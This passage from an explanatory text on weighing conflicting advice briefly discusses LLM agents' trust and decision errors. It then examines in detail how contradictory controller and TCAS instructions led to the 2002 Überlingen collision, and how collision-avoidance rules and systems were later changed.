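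A record may also change an agent's behaviour without improving its results. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) found that past experience affected which peers the agents consulted, but found no gain in the accuracy of their answers. The peers differed mainly in what evidence they could see, so past success may have been a poor guide to who could help with the next question.

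Models can make bad decisions even when given exact probabilities. In 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models how likely each possible state of the partner was, given the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. This is a reason to let ordinary code compare trust with competence, as the harness does, provided the code can also reject a suggestion that looks harmful in itself.

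## Contradictory instructions in aircraft collision avoidance

An airline crew sometimes gets opposite instructions from an air traffic controller and from the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system. International rules now require the pilots to follow the onboard system. Because the rules fix this ranking in advance, pilots don't estimate which source is more reliable in the case at hand. A designer might rank a robot's stop orders in the same way. The rules were much less clear on 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had followed the controller, and the other had followed its onboard system.

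### What each source has to go on

The onboard system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From the replies it works out their distance, direction, altitude and vertical speed, and every second it recalculates when they will be closest. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the collision, TCAS gives two kinds of warning at cruising altitude:

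- A traffic advisory comes up to 48 seconds before the closest approach. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
- A resolution advisory comes up to 35 seconds before. It is an instruction to climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet per minute, and TCAS assumes that the pilots will react within five seconds.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other gets "descend". Each crew hears only its own instruction, but a pilot who understands the system can infer the other crew's. TCAS doesn't receive controllers' instructions, and it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

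A controller has flight plans and a radar picture of all the traffic, and can act to keep aircraft apart minutes before TCAS would react. Pilots normally have to obey the controller's instructions, unlike the pilot in the earlier example, whose controller could only advise a left turn. But in 2002, controllers could not see TCAS instructions on their screens and learned of them only if a pilot reported them by radio.

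### The last fifty seconds

The aircraft were a Tupolev Tu-154M flying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and had to move between two workstations to also handle a delayed Airbus on another frequency. A second controller had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call Zurich eleven times, but could not get through.

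The controller needed to act by 21:33:49 UTC to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but gave the first instruction a minute after that.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory from TCAS | Traffic advisory from TCAS |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the pilot starts to descend within seconds |
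| 33 | Copilot: "It says 'climb'". Captain: "He is guiding us down" | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction and the captain acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent"; the pilot complies |
| About 20 | Controller reports traffic to the right at 36,000 feet; the Boeing is on the left and already lower | |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
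| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot points this out, but the descent continues | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's captain was an instructor sitting in the right-hand seat. The copilot, who twice drew attention to the TCAS instruction, sat behind the pilots and had no official role on the flight. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

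The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. The Boeing's crew reported their descent as soon as the frequency was free. Part of the message was unintelligible, and the Airbus was calling on the other frequency at the same time.

### What the rules told each crew

The Boeing's operations manual required its pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They could disregard an advisory only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and it was absolutely clear that they didn't need to change course. Both pilots had practised following advisories in a simulator, but never with a controller giving the opposite instruction.

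The Tupolev's manual contradicted itself. It described keeping a visual lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important ways to avoid collisions, with TCAS as an additional aid. It listed the response to a TCAS "climb" instruction as a recommendation, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS instruction. The crew had learned about TCAS in class and on the ground in a real cockpit, but not in a simulator. Russia didn't require the system on domestic flights, so the pilots had little experience with it.

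International guidance didn't settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". A warning against manoeuvring contrary to TCAS appeared in a different ICAO document, which mainly covered technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow a TCAS instruction that conflicted with a controller's clearance. BFU counted these unclear and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

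### An earlier warning over Japan

The same conflict had nearly caused a collision seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, near Yaizu, Japan, a Boeing 747 was climbing towards the path of a DC-10 cruising at 37,000 feet. The controllers had forgotten about the DC-10, and when an alert drew attention to it, they confused the two aircraft and told the 747 to descend. At about the same moment, TCAS issued "climb" to the 747 and "descend" to the DC-10, but both aircraft descended.

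The two aircraft, carrying 677 people, missed each other by about 130 feet, according to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), an ACAS II Bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. The 747's sudden final dive injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously. If its crew had followed the TCAS advice, the 747 would have been at about 37,800 feet when the paths crossed.

The 747's captain descended because he could see the DC-10, believed that the controller had taken it into account, and worried that the 747 could not climb safely at that height. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission tested this in a simulator and concluded that a gentle climb would have been safe. It also concluded that pilots can't accurately judge another aircraft's relative height by eye when the two approach each other at high speed and high altitude.

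The Commission recommended that ICAO explicitly tell pilots to follow TCAS when a controller's instruction conflicts with it. It adopted its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen.

Under the amended ICAO rule described in the ACAS II Bulletin, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller has given a conflicting instruction and even if they believe they can see the other aircraft, unless following it would clearly endanger their own aircraft. Even then, they must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

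### Why a fixed ranking works better here

At Überlingen, following the controller would have been safe if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the first pair of TCAS instructions would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had complied.

A third rule, from Russia's own regulations, required a pilot who noticed another aircraft on the left at the same level to descend, and one who noticed an aircraft on the right to climb. That would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up. The rule didn't apply in German airspace, but it shows that there were several workable ways to avoid the collision, which happened because the crews used different ones.

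Each crew has to choose a manoeuvre that fits what the other crew is doing, whereas the search robot at a junction has to find the better path. Knowing which advisor is usually more reliable isn't enough to make the crew's choice. The Tupolev's captain also needed to know that "climb" in one cockpit normally means "descend" in the other, and the BFU considers it possible that he didn't.

The Tupolev's crew also received evidence that made the wrong choice look better. The controller repeated the instruction to descend because nobody had acknowledged it, but the pilots took the repetition as confirmation, much as the belief update counted an operator's repeated "west" as further evidence. The controller then told the crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, because Zurich's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not yet clearly show the Boeing's descent. A crew that carefully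 weighed this information could easily have kept descending.

Russia made a similar point in a dissenting statement in the appendices to the German report, which begin with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow TCAS because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above them. But the Tupolev was still at about 36,000 feet when TCAS first issued "climb", so Russia's argument describes a later part of the descent.

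Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision because they could hear the controller, on the same frequency, telling the Tupolev to descend. But the captain was flying alone while the copilot returned from the back of the cockpit, and the TCAS instruction came during the last second of the controller's first message. Expecting crews to adjust to what they overhear is also a problem. If the Boeing had climbed to avoid the descending Tupolev just as the Tupolev's crew decided to obey TCAS after all, both would have been climbing.

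The crews also had no time to test either source. They had 36 seconds between the first resolution advisory and the collision, and the aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second. At the start of that period, each aircraft looked to the other crew about as large as an object 2.3 millimetres wide seen from a metre away. In the dark, with no horizon for reference, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height until it was too late.

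A fixed ranking can therefore be better than case-by-case judgement, even if the higher-ranked source sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose TCAS gives a harmful pair of instructions in one conflict out of 100. Suppose also that crews who judge for themselves catch every such mistake, but that each crew wrongly does the opposite of a good instruction 5% of the time. Always following TCAS leads to one dangerous manoeuvre in 100 conflicts. Judging case by case leads to almost ten, because a mistake by either crew is enough to make the manoeuvre dangerous.

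The Überlingen collision is evidence about how to design rules for advice. Human crews made the decisions under stress and with contradictory manuals, so the accident doesn't show how well an algorithm that weighs advice would have done.

### When the higher-ranked instruction is wrong

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, as the later rule requires, and this led them into the collision. When TCAS issued "increase descent" 22 seconds before impact, the Tupolev was already descending and, according to the recorded altitudes, was slightly below the Boeing, so the steeper descent brought the two aircraft closer together. If the Boeing's pilot had ignored the instruction and levelled off, they would probably have passed several hundred feet apart.

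A rule that let pilots override TCAS when it was wrong would not have helped much, because the Boeing's crew had no reliable way to tell that it was wrong. They had probably seen the Tupolev, but they couldn't judge its height. Their TCAS computer was better placed to detect the problem, since it received the Tupolev's altitude throughout.

The version of TCAS on both aircraft, version 7, could already reverse an instruction, for example from "descend" to "climb". But it did so only under strict conditions, which the designers had included to prevent frequent reversals that would make pilots distrust the system:

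- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first instruction, and at least four had to remain before the predicted collision.
- The new direction had to promise more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart already, in the new direction.

Two aircraft descending together at nearly the same rate may never meet the last condition. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev and the Boeing were still less than 100 feet apart in altitude, and neither crew received a reversal.

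Engineers had developed a software change called CP 112 before the accident. In EUROCONTROL's simulation of the collision, the changed software reversed the Boeing's instruction, and the aircraft would have stayed far enough apart if the crew had followed the reversal. The older TCAS version on the aircraft over Yaizu could not reverse its instructions in that situation. Version 7.1, which was mandatory in Europe by 2022, can do so in similar cases, according to the ACAS II Bulletin.

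The reversal makes the ranking safer without giving pilots more discretion. It also protects a crew that follows the rule from one that doesn't, but it requires enough time and a crew that promptly obeys an instruction opposite to the last one.

### Autopilots and ACAS X

At Überlingen, both crews switched off the autopilot's control of climb and descent and flew by hand. Airbus has since introduced an autopilot mode that flies resolution advisories automatically, first approved for the A380 in 2009. This removes the pilot's reaction delay and the risk that the pilot flies the wrong manoeuvre. But pilots can still disconnect it, so it might not have saved the Tupolev, whose crew had disconnected the autopilot to follow the controller at almost the same moment as TCAS issued "climb".

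A newer system, ACAS X, replaces TCAS's handwritten conditions, such as the 100-foot requirement for a reversal, with a calculation of expected penalties. Its designers, who included Kochenderfer, modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process in which the aircraft's vertical speeds can change at random. They gave a collision a very large penalty, and unnecessary alerts and reversals much smaller ones. A computer then calculated in advance the expected total penalty for each possible instruction in each state. In flight, ACAS X averages these penalties, weighted by the estimated probability of each possible current state, and issues the instruction with the lowest average.

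ACAS X therefore weighs uncertain evidence much as the planning agents in Tag and RockSample do, but it does so before the pilots hear anything. They still get a single instruction, which overrides the controller's. The technical standards for the airliner version date from 2018. A better model should make harmful instructions rarer, but the two aircraft will still be safe only if both crews follow the system's instructions.
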